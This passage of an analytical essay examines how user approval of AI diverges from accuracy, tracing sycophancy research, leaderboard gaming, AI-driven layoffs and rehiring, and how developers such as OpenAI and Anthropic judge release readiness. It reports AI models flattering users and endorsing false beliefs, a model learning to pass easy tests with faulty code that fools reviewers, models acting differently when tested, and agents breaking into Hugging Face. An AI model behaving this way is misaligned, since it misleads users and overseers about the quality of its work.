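People also rate models more highly for agreeing with them on questions that aren't factual. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. The study randomly assigned them either a sycophantic version, which endorsed their actions about as often as commercial models did, or one more inclined to disagree. The sycophantic version left people more convinced that they had been right and less willing to make amends, but they rated its answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more eager to use it again.

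Commercial models already show this tendency. In the version of their research published in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Personal advice seldom has a correct answer to check against, so this finding is evidence about what people reward and doesn't measure how often the approval was false. However, a manager who asks an AI to assess a plan to automate the email team is in much the same situation as those users.

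The preference for agreement is far from universal. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) describes an experiment in which 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then chose one to continue with. Of these participants, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that their choice gave the most useful advice. A survey that asked about usefulness might therefore have ranked the AIs differently from one that asked which AI people liked.

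A newer study, *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026), suggests that extra flattery brings little benefit over an ordinary model. On average, people rated an AI with an objective manner 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the unmodified model. Two deliberately sycophantic versions also beat the objective one on satisfaction, but neither beat the unmodified model. The unmodified model may already have been as agreeable as people wanted. The objective version may also have seemed cold, since participants found it less respectful. If so, a more tactful model could be honest without losing as much approval.

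A model that corrects people more often could score about half a point lower with users and look like a step backwards to its developer. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a model update that had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that would stop RLHF from making a model more sycophantic, but they did not test it in training. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult because polite evasion is hard to tell apart from mild endorsement.

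### Leaderboards that rank models by votes

Chatbot Arena turns users' votes into a public ranking. Many people submit their own requests, so the ranking covers a wider range of uses than most fixed tests, and developers cannot memorise the questions in advance.

Wen and colleagues point out that the voters who compare models' answers are untrained and anonymous and may spend only a minute on a comparison, while companies use the results to evaluate, train and advertise their models. Voters also judge answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this makes sycophancy worse, because someone whose question rests on a false belief is likely to prefer an answer that agrees with that belief. They have not tested this, but if they are right, independent judges would be a better source of ratings than users.

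A developer can climb such a ranking by tuning a model for the style that voters like. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high Chatbot Arena score for its Llama 4 Maverick model, but the score came from an experimental version optimised for conversation, not the version Meta released for download. A buyer who chose Maverick because of its rank would have received a different model from the one voters had rated.

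Luck can also inflate a score if a developer tests several versions in private and publishes the best result. Suppose ten versions are equally good, and chance typically moves each score up or down by 10 points (a standard error of 10). The highest of the ten scores will be about 15 points too high on average. Collecting new votes for the winning version would remove this error, but it wouldn't remove the effect of an appealing style, because new voters would like the style as much as the old ones did.

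### Persuasive models

Training can make errors more convincing only to the extent that models can persuade people, and current models are very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy questions. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI shifted people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did.

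The AI's advantage came from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. This fits Steyvers and colleagues' earlier finding that longer explanations increase people's confidence in an answer whether or not it is right. A company comparing two systems could limit both to the same length to remove one source of unearned approval.

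Hackenburg and colleagues instructed the models to persuade and did not study RLHF. Persuasive writing also helps people accept correct answers, which raises s as well as f. The email company would benefit from a system that explained a correct refund decision so clearly that the customer did not write again. Persuasive skill becomes a problem when the model applies it equally to right and wrong answers, because the reviewer's approval then does not help tell them apart.

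### Training on results that a computer can check

Developers can avoid human judgement where a computer can check the result. It can run a program's tests, compare a mathematical answer with the known one, or verify each step of a proof. The model gains nothing from a confident tone, because tone does not affect these checks.

In an additional experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the reading model only for choosing the correct answer and the programming model only for passing every test. Accuracy rose in both. False approval rose much less than under the original rewards, and overall approval rose only slightly or fell. The reading model was not rewarded for explaining its answers well, so its explanations were often unconvincing and left reviewers unsure. A company that compared the models by approval might have rejected the more accurate one.

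The quality of a check matters as much as whether a computer performs it. In the main programming experiment, a computer could also check whether a program passed the two simplest tests. The model learned to pass easy tests with faulty programs, which then fooled human reviewers who wrote easy tests of their own. Like a human reviewer, a set of tests has a false approval rate, which is the share of wrong programs that pass. Even thorough tests leave things out. METR found that maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified, partly for reasons the tests did not cover, such as code quality.

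In many office tasks, software can easily check only some of the work. For the email company, it could compare the refund amount, the dates and the customer's name with the company's records. It could not easily tell whether a reply addressed what the customer meant by an ambiguous complaint, or whether a third offer of a voucher would infuriate the customer. The developer would still need people to judge those parts, or a model that imitates their judgements.

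Suppose training against the records removed 15 of the 25 errors in every 100 replies, and managers still approved 95% of correct replies and 83% of wrong ones. Accuracy would rise from 75% to 90%, but approval would rise only from 92% to about 94%. Approval would therefore be almost the same for a system that loses the company money and one that saves it $1.90 per email. Approving so many wrong replies can hide a real improvement, and might lead the company to refuse an upgrade worth paying for.

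### From higher ratings to earlier deployment

These experiments measured ratings, opinions or accuracy, and none studied an organisation deciding whether to deploy a system. It is well established that ratings can diverge from accuracy, but the claim that this leads organisations to deploy AI sooner is an inference.

The inference is reasonable where decision-makers rely on approval, as many of the teams in the survey by Pan and colleagues appeared to do. It is weaker where they would have deployed the system anyway, for instance because they feared falling behind a competitor. It also assumes that training has raised false approval on the buyer's own task. That assumption could be wrong for a current commercial model, because developers now combine human ratings with checkable rewards. Ratings can also improve accuracy when the human or model raters have the facts, as the repaired reading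 experiment showed. A direct test would give randomly chosen managers sample replies from two systems with the same accuracy but different false approval rates, and record which managers chose to deploy.

The email company's figures show how the effect could work. If its managers treat every reply they approve as correct, an 81% approval rate implies an error rate of about 19%. That is below the break-even rate of 22.7%, so they would expect to save about $0.59 per email, or $5,900 a month. They might think this too little to justify the disruption of replacing their staff. At 92% approval, they would expect to save $22,000 a month and would find it much harder to turn down the AI. If the true error rate were 25%, the company would lose $3,500 a month at either approval rate.

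## How a good impression becomes an early deployment

The email company's managers expect to save $22,000 a month. They can still easily drop that figure if they learn it is wrong, but doing so becomes much harder once somebody has built a budget on it.

Suppose the vendor's demonstration goes well and four staff volunteer for a pilot. They enjoy new tools, they give the AI the emails that seem to suit it, and they report that it works. The finance director multiplies $22,000 by twelve, enters a saving of $264,000 in next year's budget and asks the head of customer service to deliver it. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026), more than half of the large companies that use the research firm Gartner had set someone a savings target to meet through AI. AI charges add to the department's costs, so the head of customer service can meet the target only by cutting wages.

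Those cuts remove the people who could have shown that the forecast was wrong. Experienced staff recognise a false promise about refunds, and the company could have compared their replies with the AI's replies to the same emails. They may already have complained about the AI, but managers can easily dismiss criticism from people whose jobs are at stake.

Staff also do work that nobody has written down. Forrester analyst Betsy Summers gives the examples of sensing people's moods and holding impromptu meetings (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...*). A company that doesn't know about this work cannot test whether an AI does it.

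The errors become apparent later. Staff got about 400 of the 10,000 monthly replies wrong, and the AI gets 2,500 wrong. If the AI promises a customer a refund within five days and it doesn't arrive, the customer writes again on the sixth, and the AI answers that email too. These repeat emails appear in the department's monthly report as more emails answered at $0.20 each. By the time anyone connects the complaints with the AI, the company has spent the savings and the experienced staff have found other jobs.

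### Cuts made before the results

In December 2025, Thomas Davenport of Babson College and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries. They founded the Return on AI Institute, which advises companies on AI. Only 2% of organisations had made large job cuts because of AI they had put to use, according to the institute's *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (2026). Nearly 90% had reduced or frozen hiring in anticipation of later gains. Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential* adds that 60% had reduced headcount for the same reason.

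The "thirty times" claim appears to come from dividing 60% by 2%, which exaggerates the difference. The 2% covers only large cuts, whereas the 60% seems to include cuts of every size, which the report describes as "actual or planned". An organisation that cut five jobs because its AI was already doing the work would not appear in either figure.

The 60% is also hard to reconcile with other surveys. At about the same time, more than 90% of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment. The gap is unlikely to be explained by the fact that some executives may not count cuts made in anticipation of AI as an effect of AI. In McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts*, 32% of respondents in 2025 expected AI to reduce their workforce over the next year, and 14% of respondents in 2026 reported that it had.

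The McKinsey figures suggest that many forecast job cuts don't happen, or at least take longer than expected. Executives have not become more cautious as a result, since 39% now expect AI to reduce headcount over the next year. The survey by Davenport and Srinivasan is good evidence that some organisations cut jobs based on forecasts, but it doesn't reliably show how many do.

It also found that 85% of organisations that formally report AI's value to their board or investors get high value from AI, compared with 15% of those that neither measure nor report it. The Return on AI Institute attributes the gap to rigorous tracking, but organisations with good results also have more reason to report them.

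### Whether the cuts paid off

*AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) reports on a Gartner survey of 350 executives at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion. Among the companies that had tried AI or other autonomous technology, 80% had reduced their workforce. CIO (2026) dates the survey to late 2025 and puts the average reduction at between 1% and 15%. Companies with high returns had cut jobs at nearly the same rate as companies with small or negative ones, although they should have cut the most if managers were cutting jobs where AI had proved itself.

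This fits the idea that companies decide on cuts separately from the results. It is weaker evidence that cuts don't pay, because a company that reduces its workforce by 3% may save money without noticeably changing its overall return on AI. The survey also relied on executives to report that return.

Mark Ma, who researches business technology at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues studied the effect of job cuts. They collected hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs by American public companies over five years, together with financial results and millions of employee reviews from Glassdoor. As Ma explains in Fortune, companies that announced more AI investment also announced more AI-related job cuts, and some cut jobs first to free up money for AI. Share prices barely moved on average after the layoff announcements, although some jumped, including that of the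 payments firm Block.

Employees' comments about AI became sharply more negative after their company announced AI layoffs. Companies whose staff felt worse about AI also tended to be less productive. Ma concludes that layoffs cancel out the gains from AI by turning employees against it. The first finding supports this, because the change in mood followed the announcements. The link with productivity is weaker evidence, since a company with falling sales could easily have low productivity, layoffs and unhappy staff.

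### AI washing

Some companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, a practice known as AI washing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in February 2026 that "people are blaming AI for layoffs that they would otherwise do", though he added that AI had also displaced some workers. A company may prefer telling investors that it is becoming more efficient to admitting that it hired too many people or lost customers. Ma's results suggest that investors seldom reward companies for this explanation.

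The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts job cuts by the reasons employers give. Employers cited AI in 54,836 announced cuts in 2025 and in 121,401 between January and October 2026, according to *'AI rebounding'* (Hong, 2026). The 2025 figure was about 4.5% of all the cuts the firm tracked (The Washington Times, 2026). These counts include jobs that companies cut to pay for AI, which Angelo says Microsoft and Meta have both done. Companies that do this may not believe that AI can do the work of the people they dismissed.

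The counts also miss some of AI's effect, because a company that stops replacing people who leave has no layoffs to announce. Goldman Sachs tried to include slower hiring and estimated that AI had reduced American job growth by about 16,000 a month over the previous year, according to Faisal Hoque's *AI Transformation Requires Redesigning Work, Not Cutting Roles*.

AI washing makes it harder to tell whether replacing workers with AI pays. Suppose that cuts made possible by AI raised a company's return by ten percentage points and that other cuts had no effect. If AI made possible only three in ten of the cuts attributed to it, companies reporting such cuts would show an average gain of three points, which a survey of 350 executives could easily miss. AI washing also makes AI look worse when companies rehire. If a retailer dismisses staff during a slump, blames AI and hires again when sales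 recover, its AI will seem to have failed.

### Klarna's return to human agents

Klarna, a Swedish instalment-payment company, is the best-known example of a reversal. In early 2024 it announced that its new AI assistant was doing the work of hundreds of customer service agents, but in 2025 it began recruiting human agents again. Bussewitz reports that its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged to Bloomberg that the company had relied too heavily on a chatbot to cut costs.

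The reversal was only partial. Klarna told Hong that it needed people for "complex, sensitive cases" and was directly hiring a "small number" of them. Forkast reports that Klarna rejects the word "reversal" and maintains that the assistant still does the work of more than 800 roles.

Klarna relied on more than a demonstration. After the assistant's first month, the company said that customers were as satisfied with it as with human agents and that fewer of them came back with the same problem. But an AI can match human agents' average rating and still do poorly on difficult cases. Suppose 90% of enquiries are simple, and customers rate the AI 4.5 out of 5 on those and 2.5 on the rest. Its average is 4.3, the same as for human agents rated 4.3 on both.

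If Klarna's results followed this pattern, separate scores for simple and complex enquiries would have shown the problem. Klarna would probably have introduced the assistant anyway, since it still uses it for most of the work, but it might have kept more people for the difficult cases from the start.

### Ford's veteran engineers

Ford is often cited alongside Klarna, but its case is different. Over three years, the carmaker hired 350 veteran engineers, some of them former employees and others from suppliers, to train younger staff and reprogram AI tools that were not working well. According to Rogelberg's *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* (2026), they also run compulsory weekly reviews to find design weaknesses before production. Bussewitz describes the 350 as hired or promoted, so not all were new to the company.

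Kumar Galhotra, Ford's chief operating officer, said the company had relied "more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. In SupplyChainBrain's *Ford’s AI Hiccups Lead Carmaker to Rehire ‘Gray Beard’ Engineers*, Charles Poon, who runs hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought that just introducing AI and giving it the design requirements would produce a high-quality product. Quartz (2026) reports that many of Ford's most experienced engineers had left before the company could make use of their knowledge. That does not mean they left because of AI, so Ford is a better example of overestimating AI than of replacing people with it.

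Poon's account suggests that Ford assumed the tools would work without testing them. Ford could have run them on old designs whose faults had later led to recalls, and asked experienced engineers to review the same designs. If the tools had done poorly, Ford would probably have decided differently, because its eventual remedy was to have experienced engineers review designs and improve the tools.

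Ford also credits AI with some of its quality gains. Its AI vision system uses more than 1,000 cameras across 33 plants to check things like hose and electrical connections. A camera can help to check immediately whether a cable is connected. It is much harder to tell whether a part will fail after four years, and experience with earlier models helps with that.

In June 2026 Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in J.D. Power's survey of new-car quality, up from tenth a year earlier. This rise cannot be credited to the engineers alone. Ford (2026) mentions about 300 of them among many other changes, which included replacing around two-thirds of the senior leaders in engineering, supply and manufacturing. Infotainment improved most, which Ford attributes to better software. Ford does not mention any failure of AI.

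The case also shows that errors can take years to surface. Ford had issued a record 94 recalls in 2025 by the time MENA TECH reported on its inspection systems, and most were for vehicles built before 2023. A carmaker that weakened its design reviews today might see lower costs for two or three years before the recalls began.

### Surveys of rehired workers

Beyond these two companies, most evidence on reversals comes from surveys. The most widely reported is by SHL, which sells assessment tests for job candidates and staff. In June and July 2026, a research firm surveyed 2,036 employed adults online in the United States and the United Kingdom for SHL. Among the Americans, 19% said that AI had replaced them and that the same employer had then asked them back, as did 13% of the British respondents.

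According to the headline of Hong's article, nearly 20% of workers replaced by AI are being asked back, but the 19% is a share of all the American respondents, including those whose jobs AI had never affected. That makes the figure very hard to believe. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so 19% would be roughly 30 million people, while employers cited AI in only about 176,000 announced job cuts between January 2025 and October 2026. Companies don't announce every cut, but unannounced cuts cannot plausibly explain a roughly 170-fold difference. Some respondents may have counted any reorganisation that involved AI, and others may have clicked through the questions without much thought.

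SHL also reports that 51% of the people who had been through this wanted a substantial pay rise before returning. If many of them had misunderstood the earlier question, this figure is unreliable too.

Employers are a more sensible group to survey. The staffing firm Robert Half found that 32% of American hiring managers whose organisations had cut jobs because of AI later reinstated the same or similar roles. Their reasons included knowledge of the organisation that AI could not replace (40%) and an unexpected need for human oversight (38%). But 39% cited higher demand, which would be a reason to hire even if the AI worked perfectly. Careerminds, which works with employers on layoffs, reports much more rehiring. About a third of the employers it surveyed had refilled 25% to 50% of the jobs they cut, and another 35.6% had refilled more than half.

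Employment data from the analytics company Visier shows no sign of a mass return of laid-off workers. The data covers 2.4 million employees at 142 companies, and about 5.3% of those laid off returned to the same employer, according to Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025). That rate had been fairly stable since 2018, with a recent increase that Visier could not explain. The data includes layoffs of every kind, ends in 2025, and doesn't count cases where a company filled an old job with somebody new.

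Some other figures add less evidence than they seem to. In *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*, Stan (2026) cites Forrester's figure that 55% of employers regret cutting jobs for AI. Hoque gives the same percentage from a survey of 1,000 business leaders in April 2025, so both may be reporting the same finding. Gartner's widely quoted 30% is a forecast of the share of workers displaced by AI that their employers will need to rehire by 2029. Gartner expects rehiring to cost more, whereas Forrester expects employers to refill many of the jobs abroad or at lower pay.

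### How overestimating AI can reduce output

A company can lose from overestimating AI even if it keeps all its staff. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker who sets up a project, lets an AI attempt it and then spends time t checking and correcting the result. The probability that the project ends up correct is

1 − e^(−αs − t)

Here s is the scale of the AI, which is higher for more advanced models, and α is how well scale translates into success at this particular task. Without any checking, the AI succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−αs). More checking makes each project more likely to be correct but leaves time for fewer projects. The worker therefore chooses t to maximise the expected number of correct projects:

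(1 − e^(−αs − t)) × C ÷ (t + t₀)

C is the worker's total time and t₀ is the time to set up a project. Workers know which model they are using but have to guess α. If they guess too high, they check too little.

Suppose a worker has 40 hours a week and needs an hour to set up each project, and 20 minutes of checking would fix 63% of the AI's failures. The worker believes that α is twice its true value. The formulas then give these results:

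| AI's true success rate | Rate the worker believes | Time per project after set-up | Correct projects per week | Correct projects if the worker judged the AI accurately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 35 minutes | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| 30% | 51% | 17 minutes | 21.9 | 22.6 |
| 50% | 75% | None | 20.0 | 24.5 |
| 60% | 84% | None | 24.0 | 26.0 |

The scaling paradox occurs when the company upgrades from the 30% model to the 50% model and the worker stops checking, producing fewer correct projects than with no AI. The manager may see an improvement, because the worker now finishes 40 projects a week instead of 25, an increase of about 60%.

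The company also pays for the AI on every project, including the failures. If a correct project is worth $100 and the 50% model costs $7 per project, the company makes about $1,720 a week from this worker. It would make about $2,090 without AI and $2,240 if the worker judged the AI accurately. A company that bought more AI because output was rising could therefore reduce its earnings further.

The paradox applies only over a certain range. With the 60% model, the worker still checks nothing but produces more than without AI, because the AI is good enough to make up for the lack of checking. Underestimating AI is less dangerous in the theoretical model. The worker spends too long on each project, so output grows more slowly as the AI improves, but it still grows.

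Qi and Wang's results are theoretical, and the worker who doubles α is only an illustration. Their model leaves out the harm from wrong results, which would make overestimation more damaging. It also assumes that the worker does not learn from mistakes. Qi and Wang defend this assumption by pointing out that AI models change every few months and perform very differently from one task to another, so experience with one model or task may not help much in judging the next.

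### The case for deploying early

Sometimes an organisation can find out whether an AI is right only by acting on its advice. Qi and Wang cite research by De Véricourt and Gurkan on this problem, which they call verification bias. Suppose a bank's AI recommends lending to someone the staff would turn down. The bank will learn whether the AI was right only if it makes the loan. If it always follows its staff, it could run the AI for years without discovering that the AI was better.

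This is a strong argument for deploying the bank's AI on a limited number of loans. It is much weaker for the email company, which can compare a draft reply with the customer's order without sending it. Having the AI draft replies to 1,000 emails a month would cost $200, and someone would have to check the drafts, but staff could continue to answer customers in the meantime. The company would need to send some of the AI's replies to learn how customers react, but it could correct the errors first.

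Waiting also has a cost, especially when models improve within months. Suppose an update in six months will reduce the email system's error rate from 25% to 5%. The company would then save $2.65 per email, or $26,500 a month. Launching today would lose $3,500 a month until the update, or $21,000 in total. The early launch would be worth that loss if it let the company start using the improved system at least 24 days sooner, for example because it had already connected the AI to its order records and learned which emails the AI shouldn't handle.

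However, the company could do most of that preparation while its staff still answered the email. Rapid improvement is also a reason to wait, since a company that waits six months gets a better system and avoids the old one's mistakes. The update also might not arrive on time or help with this task.

The case for moving early depends most on how easily the company can undo the decision. Suppose the managers could either dismiss the email team now or spend three months finding out whether the AI's error rate is 8% or 25%. If it is 8%, dismissing the team now would gain the company $66,000 more than waiting. If it is 25%, the company would lose $10,500 and then have to recruit and train a new team. If rebuilding the team cost $120,000, or four months' wages, dismissing it now would make sense only if the managers were at least 66% sure that the error rate was 8%. If they could bring the team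 back at no cost, they would need to be only 14% sure.

The managers may feel much more than 66% sure, but their approval rate does not justify that confidence. They would have more reason to move early if they used temporary staff, whom they could call back within days, or if the AI's errors showed up quickly and cost little to fix. A bank or a carmaker can't rely on either when few people know how to do the work and a bad loan or a faulty part takes years to discover.

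A hiring freeze is easier to undo than layoffs because the people who know the work are still there to check the AI and train newcomers. But the longer the freeze lasts, the harder it is to undo. If the email company replaced no departing staff for three years, it could be left with a few experienced people and nobody ready to take over from them.

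## How AI developers decide that a model is ready for release

AI developers also have to decide when a system is good enough to release, and a bad release can reach hundreds of millions of people within a day. They have far more tests and expertise than the email company, but they also rely on users' approval, because users rate replies all the time and the ratings cost almost nothing to collect.

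### OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users. Four days later, the company began withdrawing the new version because it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, on May 2, the more detailed *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

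OpenAI's update combined several changes. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI then ran its usual checks. Results on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, conversation and personality generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old one. Those users seemed to like the update. But because user approval had also helped to shape the model, the A/B test was unlikely to expose a flaw that relying on approval had introduced.

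The warning came from experienced staff who talk to each new model before launch, in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI researchers were working on related issues such as emotional reliance, but none of the company's pre-release tests measured sycophancy.

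OpenAI released the model despite a vague unease about it, because test results were good and users had responded well. By Sunday, April 27, two days of monitoring had shown that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

The favourable figures measured users' approval, so a larger A/B test would probably not have revealed the problem. The fixed tests included questions with correct answers, but a model can solve equations correctly and still tell someone that a reckless plan is brilliant.

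This does not mean that impressions are generally more reliable than numbers. Suppose testers sense that something is wrong with three updates, and only one turns out to be bad. A developer that acted on every warning would hold back two good updates along with the bad one. A better response would be to measure the suspected problem. OpenAI could have given the old and new versions 200 questions in which the user held a mistaken belief and counted how often each version agreed. If agreement had risen from 20% to 35%, the margin of error on that 15-point increase would have been about nine points, small enough to show that the change was real.

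OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a launch. It also committed to blocking launches over testers' concerns even when A/B tests look good, and planned to let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, it said it would weigh users' long-term satisfaction heavily. That would help where users eventually find out whether the advice was good, as customers did in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, but someone who quits a job on a chatbot's encouragement may never learn how staying would have turned out.

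### Staff opinion and capability thresholds

Developers also have to judge whether a model has become capable enough to be dangerous. Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for this, including one for models that greatly speed up AI research. Here, underestimating the model leads to a premature release.

Anthropic has used staff surveys to help judge whether a model is ready for release, and has published the results in system cards, which describe a model's tests. For Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025, it surveyed 18 employees, most of them heavy users of its coding agent. None thought the model could fully automate a junior researcher's job, although the median estimate was that it had doubled the respondent's own productivity. Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, did so well on most of the automated tests that they could no longer rule out that it had reached that threshold, and the survey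 became the main evidence. None of the 16 respondents thought that better tools could, within three months, make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher.

A survey of 16 people can easily miss a minority view. If 10% of the technical staff had believed that the model could replace a researcher, a random sample of 16 would include none of them nearly one time in five. Surveying everyone would fix that but still produce only opinions. The programmers in METR's first trial were wrong about whether AI sped up their own work. The Anthropic staff worked for a company that wanted to release the model, and they had to forecast what it might do with tools that did not yet exist.

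There is a case for Anthropic asking its staff whether the model could replace a colleague. They had used it on real research, and the question covers skills that tests leave out, such as noticing that an experiment is pointless. But Anthropic could have learned more by giving the model and some new researchers the same week of work and having senior staff mark the results without knowing which were the model's.

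Anthropic's policy from July 2026 made the threshold numerical, setting it at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, provided that AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup could plausibly have passed two.

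METR, which read the private version, used one of Anthropic's leading indicators to calculate that the speed-up was 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

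METR later made its own estimate from Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark scores. It found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The index alone therefore could not show whether the company's rate of improvement had more than doubled.

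Anthropic's staff, meanwhile, informally reported that internal models made them about 12 times as productive. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, argues that this is compatible with overall progress only doubling. Better algorithms are one source of progress and more computing power is another, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for the total to double. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, then

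speed-up in algorithmic progress = √(speed-up in labour)

A threefold speed-up in algorithms would therefore need a ninefold speed-up in labour, and more once the easier ideas run out. Allowing for uncertainty in the first step, Cotra gets a range of 4 to 9 times at the start and perhaps 10 times today. Staff reports of 5 or 15 times would have seemed to fit such a wide range almost as well, so the match does little to confirm the actual reports. But the calculation shows why a developer can't judge its overall progress by asking employees how much faster they work, even if their answers are accurate.

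### OpenAI's measurements of research tasks

OpenAI has tried to measure how often its agents succeed at the work its researchers give them. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18, it estimated the share of tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the figures by the time a person would need:

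| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success also depended heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). A survey asking researchers whether agents were "good at research" would not have shown this difference.

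OpenAI described how it makes such estimates in an earlier report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September with data up to July. It used an AI agent to judge from real work sessions whether each task had succeeded and how long a person would have needed. It counted only tasks whose true outcome it could establish, and dropped any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

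If the November figures use the same method, leaving out tasks without a clear outcome could change the success rate considerably. Suppose researchers delegated 1,000 tasks, 600 had a clear outcome, and agents completed 276 of those, or 46%. If agents succeeded at only 20% of the other 400, the overall rate would be about 36%. If they succeeded at 60%, it would be about 52%. The classifier can also make mistakes. If it recognised 95% of successes but also counted 13% of failures as successes, a true success rate of 40% would appear as about 46%.

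Researchers also changed what they delegated between March and October. If they gave agents only the two kinds of work for which Udinmwen gives success rates, raising the share of monitoring from 30% to 50% would lift the overall rate from 41% to 52% without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI cannot say how much of the rise came from better models rather than better choices of what to delegate. Those choices alone are unlikely to explain it, because success doubled on the shorter tasks and nearly tripled on the longer ones.

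Even so, these figures are much more useful than a general opinion for deciding what to delegate. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and briefing an agent and checking its result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher does the task by hand. At a 46% success rate, delegating takes about two hours and seven minutes on average. At 25%, it takes two hours and 45 minutes, which still saves 15 minutes. But this assumes that the researcher spots every failure within that half hour, and the researchers OpenAI interviewed complained about "AI slop" and poor research judgement.

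In a survey of 101 people included in the same November report, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The trade was hypothetical, and the answer doesn't show which tasks would go undone.

OpenAI announced in September that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents were completing about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided. In the first half of the year, more than half of the successful tasks of that length had involved at least one human intervention. These figures are compatible with the announcement, because people direct the "intern" and because a system that can do a task may still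 usually fail at it. But a buyer who heard only the announcement could easily expect agents to complete such tasks unaided far more often than they do.

Anthropic, using a different measure, estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Some of the ratings behind the estimate come from Claude itself. The 26% is therefore not comparable with OpenAI's 46%, and neither figure measures how much sooner a model is finished.

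### Outside assessors

Companies made all of these judgements about their own products. Outsiders used to test mainly the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late because a model can do serious harm while its developer is still using it internally. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, cites the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Final tests also cannot show how well a company supervises its models, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested.

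METR reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 would not dangerously automate research. According to the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR saw a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR could ask about the evidence, but Anthropic chose what to show.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it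 considers a redaction justified.

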